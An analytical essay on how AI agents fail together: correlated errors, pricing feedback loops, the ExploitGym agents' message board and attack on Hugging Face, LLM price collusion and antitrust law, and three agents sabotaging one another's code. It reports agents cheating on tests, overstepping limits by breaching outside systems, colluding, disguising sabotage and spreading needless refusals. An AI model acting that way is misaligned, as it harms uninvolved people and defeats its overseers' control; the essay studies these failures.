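These are striking examples, not measured rates, and the post doesn't compare them with people doing the same tasks. That comparison matters because a shared task can itself lead to similar choices. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that language models' open-ended writing is remarkably uniform, and found that much of the measured similarity came from answering the same prompt, although some remained after allowing for this. Human programmers starting the same game might also choose similar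 branch names, but it is hard to believe that 18 out of 30 would independently choose the same one.

### Would a variety of models help?

Employers and others who deploy agents can reduce this problem by using different models, but this helps much less than it would if the models' rankings were independent. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, twenty firms rank applicants for the same job, and each interviews its top quarter. If all the firms use one model, they interview the same people and leave out the other 75%. If each picks a language model at random, about 20% of applicants still get no interview. With independent rankings, the figure would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the 20% may be poor candidates whom every firm should reject.

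Variety can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the five employers replace their shared program with five independent ones, each of which wrongly rejects 30% of good applicants. Only 0.243% of good applicants are now rejected by all five employers, down from 20%, but the average number of wrong rejections per good applicant rises from 1 to 1.5. Most people would probably accept that trade in hiring. It looks worse in a hospital, where a patient may see only one doctor's system and so doesn't benefit from the others being independent.

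Combining several models' answers doesn't reliably remove this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the rest. Chen likewise found that combining models rarely beat the best one on tasks with checkable answers, unless there was a strong signal about which model to trust for each question.

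Arguably, a shared system can also be better for people. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) dispute that monoculture shuts more people out of work, though Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 warning about monoculture. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and every job is filled, ten people go without, whether or not the firms share a ranking. When firms share a ranking, the runner-up at one firm becomes the first choice at the next, whereas someone whom every firm ranks second can still end up with nothing if the rankings vary. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when all decisions come from one algorithm.

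When firms share a ranking, successful applicants may get jobs they like better. In Peng and Garg's model (*Monoculture in Matching Markets*, 2023), these applicants get offers from more firms, so on average they end up at firms they prefer. Variety in how firms rank applicants mostly helps people who can send many applications. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job when all firms used the same model, and about seven times as likely when the firms' preferences were random.

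Hedden and Raghavan's argument depends on a fixed number of places. They grant that a shared system excludes more people when each program has a pass mark, as in the five-employer example. But they reply that such an example relies on there being more jobs when employers use different programs. This objection is fair for hiring, but much weaker when one person's success doesn't take a place from someone else. If five banks' fraud filters all freeze an honest customer's account, no other customer gains an account. Variety is most valuable in cases like this, where a second opinion could help somebody with little harm to anyone else.

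Using models from different vendors doesn't guarantee independent errors, however. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different providers correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. When a leading model was paired with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, their errors correlated at only 0.07. But the leading models were also more accurate on this test, so an operator who wants independent errors may have to accept a higher error rate.

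Adding more models can't make up for a strong correlation. If N models' errors are equally large and each pair has correlation r, averaging their estimates is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between small models estimating rough quantities. At that correlation, thirty models are equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones, and adding more could not raise that number above 1.7. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others, so choosing from different families would not have helped.

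An operator would do better to choose models by comparing their errors on the same cases. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two distinct models with the most similar errors came from different families, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Replacing a single Qwen judge with a team of models improved the result by 10 points when the team was the one whose errors overlapped least with the judge's, and by 3 points when it was the one whose errors overlapped most. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study tested just six teams and two judges.

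## Feedback loops and behaviour that spreads between agents

Agents can fail together because they share a model, even without any contact, or because each responds to what the others do, even if they have nothing else in common. In a feedback loop, each agent's output becomes another's input, so a small change in one agent's output can come back to it larger. In a cascade, an error or a behaviour passes from agent to agent and grows or spreads along the way.

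### A $23 million book about flies

In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than $1 million for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook. Michael Eisen, a biologist whose lab wanted a copy, followed the prices for several days and explained them on his blog. One seller set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, while the rival set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's.

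Each rule makes some sense. The first keeps a seller just below the competition. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't have the book and planned to buy the rival's copy if an order came in, which would require a margin. But once each seller has responded to the other, both prices have risen by this factor:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Prices that rise by 26.8% a round double in just under three rounds. The more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93 before the first seller's price dropped to $106.23. The second seller's price then fell to $134.97, again 1.270589 times the first seller's, so at least one of the two pricing rules was still running.

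Nobody lost much, since used copies cost about $35. If a person had fixed either seller's price, the other seller's rule would have kept that price steady too, so nearly all of the rise came from the two rules acting together.

### When a deviation grows

An agent's response is the change in its output when its input changes by one unit. Suppose two shops use these rules:

price A = $10 + 0.5 × price B

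price B = $10 + 0.5 × price A

The prices balance at $20 each. If a typing error raises A's price to $24, B moves to $22, A to $21, B to $20.50 and A to $20.25. Each full round leaves a quarter of the error, because the product of the two responses is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In general:

deviation after n rounds = first deviation × (response of A × response of B)ⁿ

A deviation dies out if the product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

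| Product of the responses | $1 deviation after 3 rounds | $1 deviation after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 cents | 0.1 cents |
| 0.9 | 73 cents | 35 cents |
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 1.268 (the book sellers) | $2.04 | $10.78 |

At exactly 1, the deviation never goes away. Two warehouse robots could get stuck like this if they met in a corridor, each backed out to let the other through, and both tried again after the same delay.

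In a loop of more than two agents, the product includes every agent's response, so an engineer can't tell whether the loop is safe by testing one agent. A shop with a response of 1.27 does no harm when its rival has a response of 0.7, because the product is 0.889. The book sellers' rules had no fixed part like the $10 above, so a product below 1 would have pushed both prices towards zero. If each had undercut the other by 0.17%, prices would have halved about every 200 rounds.

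A loop with a product below 1 can still enlarge a lasting change:

final change = initial push / (1 − product)

If A's fixed part rises permanently by $3, A's price ends up $4 higher when the product is 0.25 and $30 higher when the product is 0.9.

These formulas assume that the responses stay the same, but in practice a price cap may take effect, or a person may notice and step in. So the product shows whether a small disturbance will start to grow, but not where it will stop.

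### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered in little more than half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points. According to the official report, published that September by staff of the market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the market was already nervous when a mutual fund company started a selling program at 2:32 p.m. The program was to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, a type of bet on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

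High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

That loop alone might not have been enough. The program sold 9 contracts for every 100 traded, so the loop could amplify itself only if each contract the program sold led to more than 11 further trades within about a minute. Traders might reach that number by repeatedly reselling the same contracts. In a second loop, falling prices led other traders to sell or withdraw, which pushed prices down further.

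The exchange's system then halted trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. No news arrived in those five seconds, which suggests that the traders' responses to one another caused much of the fall. By the end, more than 20,000 trades in individual shares and funds had gone through at prices at least 60% away from those shortly before, some at a cent. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

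People still disagree about the cause. CME Group, which ran the E-mini market, denied that the fund's sale had set off the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (2017) concluded from trading records that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders behaved much as they did on other days, but faced unusually heavy selling. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said the orders had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty.

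Much of this argument is about who caused the initial disturbance, but how strongly the market amplified it matters more for preventing another crash. Punishing one trader removes one source of disturbance, but if the product of the responses stays above 1, another disturbance can have the same result.

### From prices to behaviour

Behaviour spreads in a similar way, except that the number of agents grows and not a price. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, which is the average number of others that each infected person infects. For agents, it can be written as:

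reproduction number = agents reached × chance that each adopts the behaviour

Suppose each agent's messages reach four others. If each recipient has a 30% chance of copying a mistake, the reproduction number (the average number of agents that copy the mistake from each agent that has it) is 1.2, and the mistake tends to spread. If the chance is 20%, the number is 0.8, and a mistake that starts with one agent affects 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents on average, including the first. A modest difference in how readily agents copy one another can therefore determine whether a mistake dies out. The calculation assumes that most of the agents reached have not already adopted the mistake. It also fits a message board poorly, because a single post there can reach everyone.

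### Six assistants on a chat server

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six language-model agents in a live laboratory in February 2026. Each agent had its own virtual machine, memory files and email account, and could talk to people and other agents on the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

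Many of the failures involved only one agent. For example, an agent called Ash gave 124 email records to someone who was not its owner. It also disabled its own email program to protect another non-owner's secret, so its owner had to reinstall the program.

The researchers began studying loops after two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly and their owner panicked and shut one down. It turned out later that a person had been prompting them every few messages. To create a real loop, the researchers then told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question.

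The two versions of the paper give different durations for this exchange. The February text, *Agents of Chaos* (2026), reports at least nine days and about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The version on the project's website, which appears to be later and links to the chat logs, says the agents ended the exchange themselves after about an hour. The shorter figure is probably right. Little computing was wasted either way, since 60,000 tokens is only about 45,000 words.

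Programs that agents leave running could be a more lasting problem. A researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file that each check would change. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources and create programs that were hard to shut down, but it left the existing two running.

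In other cases, instructions or rumours spread between agents. One researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for the chat server and store a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions until it complied. Ash emailed Flux to try to get that agent to shut down, and removed people from the server. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to control that agent too.

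In a case added after the two weeks, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and reported a made-up emergency in which a named person was threatening him. Ash sent the accusation to its entire mailing list, and several recipients asked about it within minutes. If the accused had been a real person, an agent he had never dealt with would have defamed him.

Caution also spread between agents. When a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. The two later read each other's summaries of the day. Doug warned that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. Shapira and colleagues found no record of this new policy in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted.

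Agreement between the two agents could also be misleading. Both rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's Discord account. They checked the claim by asking that same account, from which an impostor would also have replied, and then congratulated each other on catching the trick. They happened to be right, but the second agent's agreement added almost no evidence because both relied on the same flawed check.

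The researchers were looking for failures, and they went against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, by letting several people use it. One agent refused every attempt to make it broadcast malicious instructions to others. The study shows that instructions and false claims can pass between agents, but it can't be used to estimate a reproduction number.

### Trusting too much and too little

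Two experiments by Anthropic come closer to measuring how readily agents believe one another. In the first, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on four scripted scouts, each reporting on part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Its lies would eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports, because the reports overlapped, but nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable.

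As the scouts lied more often, the accuracy of routing decisions fell to 0.62 for Anthropic's Sonnet models but stayed near 0.85 for its more capable Mythos 5. The scouts followed a script and never reacted to the agent or one another, so the experiment tests one step in the spread of false information rather than a whole cascade. It does suggest that some models are considerably more likely than others to pass on a falsehood.

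The second experiment used a "hidden profile", a type of puzzle that psychologists have long given to human groups. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, for example in a hiring decision, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had information of its own, and this should have led the group to the right one.

Over 400 runs per model, a majority of agents chose the right option about 85% of the time in groups of Mythos 5, but only 17–36% of the time in groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If four agents each voted by tossing a coin, at least three would choose the right option 31% of the time, so for most models the discussion seems to have helped little or not at all.

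The agents trusted an unreliable source too much in the first experiment and gave too little weight to a colleague with new information in the second. Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical in general would help with the first problem but worsen the second. An agent that is less likely to adopt a peer's error may also be less likely to adopt a correction. People also make the second mistake, known as the hidden-profile mistake, though Anthropic did not test human groups on the same puzzles.

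### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on several of its models. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. The most detailed account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

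Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and noticed traces of other agents in a software service that they all used. On 8 July, one agent turned the service into a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

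Much of this happened because the agents wrongly believed that a grader would check how they had obtained their answers. They had found an easy way to produce the answers, but a published description of the test led them to expect this additional check, which OpenAI's version did not include. The warning spread on the board, and agents attacked Hugging Face largely to find clues about the grader. Unlike Anthropic's scouts, these agents did not have to lie for the error to spread. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), all this work did not raise the agents' scores.

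On 11 July one agent found a weakness, a second confirmed it on the board, and hundreds dropped what they were doing to join the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time soon took part. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the results would be useful to everyone on the board, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Anderson reproduces the reasoning of one agent that gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue.

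In another case, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the second was a peer with no right to authorise anything.

Other agents read about the attack on the board, called it unethical and left. When one suggested emailing the owner of an outside dataset to ask for access, another rejected the idea as manipulation. OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

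The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, as well as passwords and similar credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into a user's account on another, unnamed service. The people affected had no part in OpenAI's test.

OpenAI's supervisors had missed several chances to intervene. One team had seen an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to discover agents using a board to move through the network, but the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI believes that its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which was not running during this test, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

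### Did the group make its members worse?

Anderson argues that the group made individual agents' failings worse. The clearest example is the agent that resumed after "GO", because it had already decided the action was wrong. Some agents also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing the test, so that others could learn from the results. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this.

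But Anderson also thinks that the agents who found the board were probably already trying to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The board therefore attracted agents that were stuck, and only a small minority of agents in the test used it. The volunteers' sacrifice is also less impressive than it looks, because recruiters often approached agents that had little budget left or believed their runs were already spoiled.

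The 90% figure probably also exaggerates the group's influence. It covers only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, so it excludes any that looked at the board and quickly left. OpenAI suspects that the agents' habit of communicating without authorisation came from training in which they were supposed to work together. If so, some of their readiness to cooperate existed before they joined the board.

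There is much stronger evidence that the group made its members more capable. Agents used access and discoveries that others had shared, and Wijk and colleagues judge that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones alone. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) took the incident as a reason to try having similar agents work together on a worthwhile problem. It is less clear how far the group changed what its members were willing to do. Attacking an outside company is very different from cheating on a test, so an inclination to cheat doesn't fully explain the attack. A good experiment would give agents with and without a message board the same impossible tasks and the same opportunity to attack a simulated company, then count how many in each group attacked it.

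Wijk and colleagues could not run that experiment on the main model involved because OpenAI no longer made it available. There were about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The quoted examples show that peers influenced some agents, but they don't show how many agents would have behaved differently alone.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of spread can be limited. Anderson cites experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) in which the spread of bad behaviour between agents was easy to reduce. He cautions that this may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would catch on in a real swarm. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT.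 That test measured the model's own conduct, but agents that are less willing to attack should also be harder to recruit.

Deleting the messages had much less effect. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service after the outage in early July, it happened to erase the earlier message board. By 8 July the agents had a new one, because they still had impossible tasks and could still reach one another through the service.

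## Collusion and conflict between agents with different goals

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were all working on the same test, but other agents serve people or companies whose interests conflict. Rival shops may use pricing programs to compete for the same customers, and two engineers may have their agents change the same code in incompatible ways. Such agents can harm outsiders by cooperating, as when pricing programs keep prices high for customers, or by working against each other, if the conflict damages a service that other people rely on.

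### When high prices can last

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high by adjusting to each other, without an explicit agreement. Each seller keeps its price up because it expects that cutting it would lose money in the long run. The loop between the two Amazon booksellers was not tacit collusion, because their fixed rules ignored profit.

Suppose three sellers offer the same product, and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If all three charge the price a monopolist would choose, they share a profit of $300 a day, or $100 each. If one seller cuts its price by a cent, it gets every customer and makes almost $300 that day. The next day, the other two respond by starting a permanent price war in which nobody makes a profit.

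Let w be the weight a seller puts on the next period, so that a dollar of profit tomorrow is worth w dollars today. Keeping the price high is then worth:

100 + 100w + 100w² + … = 100 / (1 − w)

Undercutting is worth 300, once. High prices hold if 100 / (1 − w) is at least 300, which means that w must be at least 2/3, or 0.67. With n equal sellers, undercutting multiplies a seller's profit by n for one day, and the condition becomes:

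w ≥ 1 − 1/n

With eight sellers, the required weight is 0.875, because each seller gets only an eighth of the profit and so is more tempted to undercut the others.

The weight depends on interest rates, how likely the market is to continue, and how long a period lasts. A seller that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's has a weight of 0.9 if prices change once a year and 0.9997 if they change every day. Programs that reprice daily can therefore easily meet the condition, even with eight sellers.

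High prices are harder to sustain when sellers are slow to notice a rival's price cut. If noticing takes k periods, the seller who undercuts earns the whole market's profit for k periods, so high prices hold only if wᵏ is at least 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of sellers and w is the weight each seller gives next period's profit relative to this period's. With three sellers, increasing the delay from one period to five raises the minimum w from 0.67 to 0.92. Software that constantly checks rivals' prices removes this delay.

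The condition is also easier to meet when customers have favourite brands, because a price cut wins fewer of them. The general form is:

w ≥ (profit from undercutting − shared profit) / (profit from undercutting − profit in a price war)

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated a market of this kind with four sellers. Each earns 0.20 per period at the monopoly price and about 0.08 at competitive prices. A seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 earns 0.34 while the others keep theirs unchanged. The weight sellers must place on future profit to sustain the monopoly price is then 0.14 / 0.26, or about 0.54, compared with 0.75 when all customers go to the cheapest seller.

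Sellers that meet the condition may still price competitively instead of colluding. Competitive pricing is also stable, because no seller gains by raising its price alone. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) notes that the theory shows which outcomes sellers can sustain but doesn't predict which one they will reach.

### Learning programs and petrol stations

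*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied pricing programs that use Q-learning, which try different prices and keep updating their estimates of how much profit each will bring in each situation. In a simulated market, the programs consistently learned to charge more than competing sellers would, although they could not communicate. When one cut its price, the others charged low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones. This punishment is milder than a permanent price war, so it deters only sellers that put more weight on the future than a permanent price war would require. The result held when sellers had different costs and when the number of sellers changed.

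The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no list of stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Because stations that chose the software might have differed from the rest in other ways, the researchers relied on whether the brand's headquarters had adopted it.

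A 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues found that, in areas with two competing stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. The published version kept the finding that both had to adopt. This is close to a field measurement of a combined effect, and the whole 28% counts as combined because adoption by one station alone did not change margins.

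Assad and colleagues found that stations without a local competitor did not gain from the software. If it were simply better at judging how much drivers would pay, those stations should have gained too. But the study measures margins and doesn't show how the programs arrived at their prices.

### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran two language-model agents for 300 periods in much the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They prompted each agent to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning cooperation or retaliation. The agents could affect each other only through their prices. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, and GPT-5.2 agents did the same in a later version of the paper.

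Small changes in the wording of the prompts made a large difference. When the prompt repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, the sellers earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. When it mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents kept prices up. They rewound a simulation, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and resumed the simulation. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause.

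In Anthropic's version, three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One agent argued in the first round that a price war would hurt everyone's margins, and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes similar price floors in a simulated auction where models from several developers had an optional chat channel.

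When Anthropic removed every direct communication channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but matching prices are weak evidence of it by themselves. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if they were competing fiercely, and Anthropic does not report how far the matched prices were above wholesale.

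*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how patience affects pricing by telling each agent to maximise profit over a longer or shorter time. Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price, two impatient ones charged about the competitive price, and a mixed pair charged 10% more. The researchers also added more patient sellers.

| Patient sellers | Weight required by the simple formula | Price above the competitive level |
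|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 3% |

The drop from three sellers to five fits the formula, but the rise from two to three does not. Part of that rise may be arithmetic, because more sellers push the competitive price down and the same price is then a larger percentage above it. In Lee's market, for example, the monopoly price is about 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four.

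Lee tested inexpensive models from four companies in four-seller markets. When all the sellers ran the same model, Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, Gemini 72%, DeepSeek 24% and GPT none. The GPT agents earned no extra profit because their prices drifted above what a monopolist would charge and they lost sales, not because they were competing. An inspector who looked only at the sellers' profits would miss the high prices customers faced.

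In mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the highest price. Claude and DeepSeek priced a few cents below it and took more of the profit, while GPT took the least. A regulator who fined whichever seller raised the price would therefore punish one that gained less from the increase than some of its rivals.

The way a company deploys a model also affects how its agents set prices. Bichler and colleagues found that language-model agents kept prices high when they saw the full price history and chose a new price every round. When agents received summaries and periodically set the probability of charging each price, copies of the same model competing with one another moved towards competitive prices. An auditor who examined only the model and the prompt could miss this difference.

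Evidence conflicts on whether telling agents not to collude helps. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. But Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which agents chose quantities rather than prices. In that experiment, prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

### How far the experiments carry over

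All these simulations simplify the market. For example, costs mostly stay fixed, and no new competitor arrives to undercut the others. Calvano et al. and Fish et al. partly address this by varying costs or demand, and they still find high prices. The evidence from petrol stations also shows that margins can rise in a real market.

Real sellers also differ from one another more than most simulated ones do. Keppo and colleagues found that such differences can protect customers. The price increase fell from 22% to 7% when one agent had less data about its rival's past prices, and pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevented lasting collusion. In Lee's experiment, markets with different models were on average no less collusive than markets with a single model, but this is compatible with Keppo's results because Lee gave every model the same instructions and data. Differences in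 patience or information seem to help more than differences in who supplies the model. Pairing a large model with a smaller one also made almost no difference in Keppo's experiment.

Critics of the early work doubted that any shop would use programs that learn so slowly. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, programs that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle. At one price change an hour, 100,000 rounds take more than eleven years. These programs mostly settled at competitive prices, so their slowness was bad for customers. The objection largely doesn't apply to language models because they are already trained. Lee reports that the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment reached high prices within a few dozen rounds.

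Showing that high prices result from collusion is harder. Petrol stations all charge more when oil prices rise, and learning programs can get stuck at a high price if they stop experimenting before they find that undercutting is more profitable. Lee cites several studies suggesting that some apparent collusion arises this way. In Bichler and colleagues' tests, copies of one standard learning program stayed near the maximum price even though the program does not account for how its price will affect a rival's future behaviour.

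One way to tell the difference is to cut one seller's price and see whether the others retaliate. Calvano and colleagues' programs did, and Fish and colleagues found a similar pattern in their agents' prices. But once Lee's mixed markets had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. The threat of retaliation therefore can't fully explain why those prices stayed high.

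Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm customers whatever the agents' reasoning. This is true, but the reason for the high prices still matters when choosing a remedy. More experimentation might help a program that is stuck at a high price, but it would do little for one that keeps its price high to avoid retaliation. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

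### What competition law covers

Under American antitrust law, a violation generally requires an agreement between competitors, so high prices alone are usually legal. The main cases so far concern companies that share a pricing program, particularly one that uses their confidential data.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department accused it of helping landlords fix rents by sharing information through the software, and the two sides settled in November 2025. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). According to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data to determine rents and training its models on data from active leases.

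RealPage must also remove or redesign features that restrict rent cuts or align prices between competitors, ProPublica reported. A monitor will check compliance for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025). The settlement lasts seven years, though Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure* notes that it can end after four if the Justice Department thinks further oversight is unnecessary.

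Two federal appeals courts have ruled differently on claims against hotels that used the same pricing software. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim against Las Vegas casino hotels. On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit let a similar claim against Atlantic City casino hotels proceed, the first such decision by a federal appeals court. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* attributes the difference to the alleged facts rather than a conflict over the law. The Atlantic City plaintiffs say the hotels supplied confidential data, accepted about 90% of the recommended prices, and raised their rates while occupancy fell. The Third Circuit has not found that any of this happened, and it stressed that pricing algorithms are not unlawful in themselves.

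Some states have passed their own laws. A federal court injunction is blocking New York's law on rent-pricing software. The state asked the court to lift the injunction on 13 October 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026).

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and looser coordination between companies. According to Mondaq's *Europe steps up antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing*, the *Eturas* case, which concerned travel agencies on a common booking system, established that companies can break this rule through a shared system without an explicit agreement. They can protect themselves by publicly distancing themselves from the arrangement or reporting it.

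Crowell & Moring's *7th EU Competition Law Conference* (2026) reports that the European Commission accepts independent programs relying on public information as lawful in principle. The Commission does see problems with using software to police an existing cartel, agreeing to use the same algorithm, and coordinating through a shared platform, and EU guidance treats algorithms as agents of the companies that use them, according to the same report. The Commission is also reviewing pricing algorithms more broadly. Its acting competition chief said in March 2026 that staff had already found "red flags" (Crofts, 2026, *Pricing algorithms throwing up 'red flags' in EU scrutiny, McCallum says*).

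Customers could pay the same inflated price in both versions of Anthropic's pricing game, but these rules would probably treat the two versions differently. When agents agree on minimum prices in a private channel, they do what a human cartel does, and a company could hardly excuse itself by blaming its software. RealPage's restrictions would not stop agents from matching prices on a public board, because the restrictions mainly concern confidential data and these agents use only public information.

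### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic also studied what happens when agents can't all succeed, in an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. In each run, it started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. It told them to rewrite a program on a fourth machine, but gave each a different target programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs for each model.

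All the models soon assumed that the other agents were deliberately obstructing them. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own by shutting down rival programs, taking away access and disguising what they were doing. Any one of them working alone could presumably have done the rewriting without conflict.

The outside victims would be the program's users. One agent, running on Mythos Preview, worried that an endless struggle would make the live service unusable. It considered locking out the other agents to prevent this, but recognised that doing so might harm real colleagues.

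Anthropic sorted the results into four groups:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a resolution |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on after four hours |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic says this was partly because the older models did not consider the other agents' goals. Agents that reached a truce often realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Some apologised and removed their malicious code.

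The more capable agents did not always act peacefully. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others, then reversed this before they agreed on a truce. The 98% describes only how the runs ended, and a good deal of sabotage could have come first. All three agents ran on the same model, which may have helped them understand one another. Agents from different companies might find it harder to reach a truce.

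Giving three people contradictory orders would cause trouble too, so this could be seen as a management mistake. Anthropic did not run the experiment with people, so the results can't show that agents handle such orders worse than people do. But most engineers who found a colleague undoing their work would probably ask about it before retaliating.

### Whom a truce leaves out

The three agents had instructions for three different languages, so at most one could carry out its instructions in full, whether the agents used force, stayed passive or agreed to a truce. A truce stops the sabotage, but it can still leave two users without the work they asked for, and they may not find out until later.

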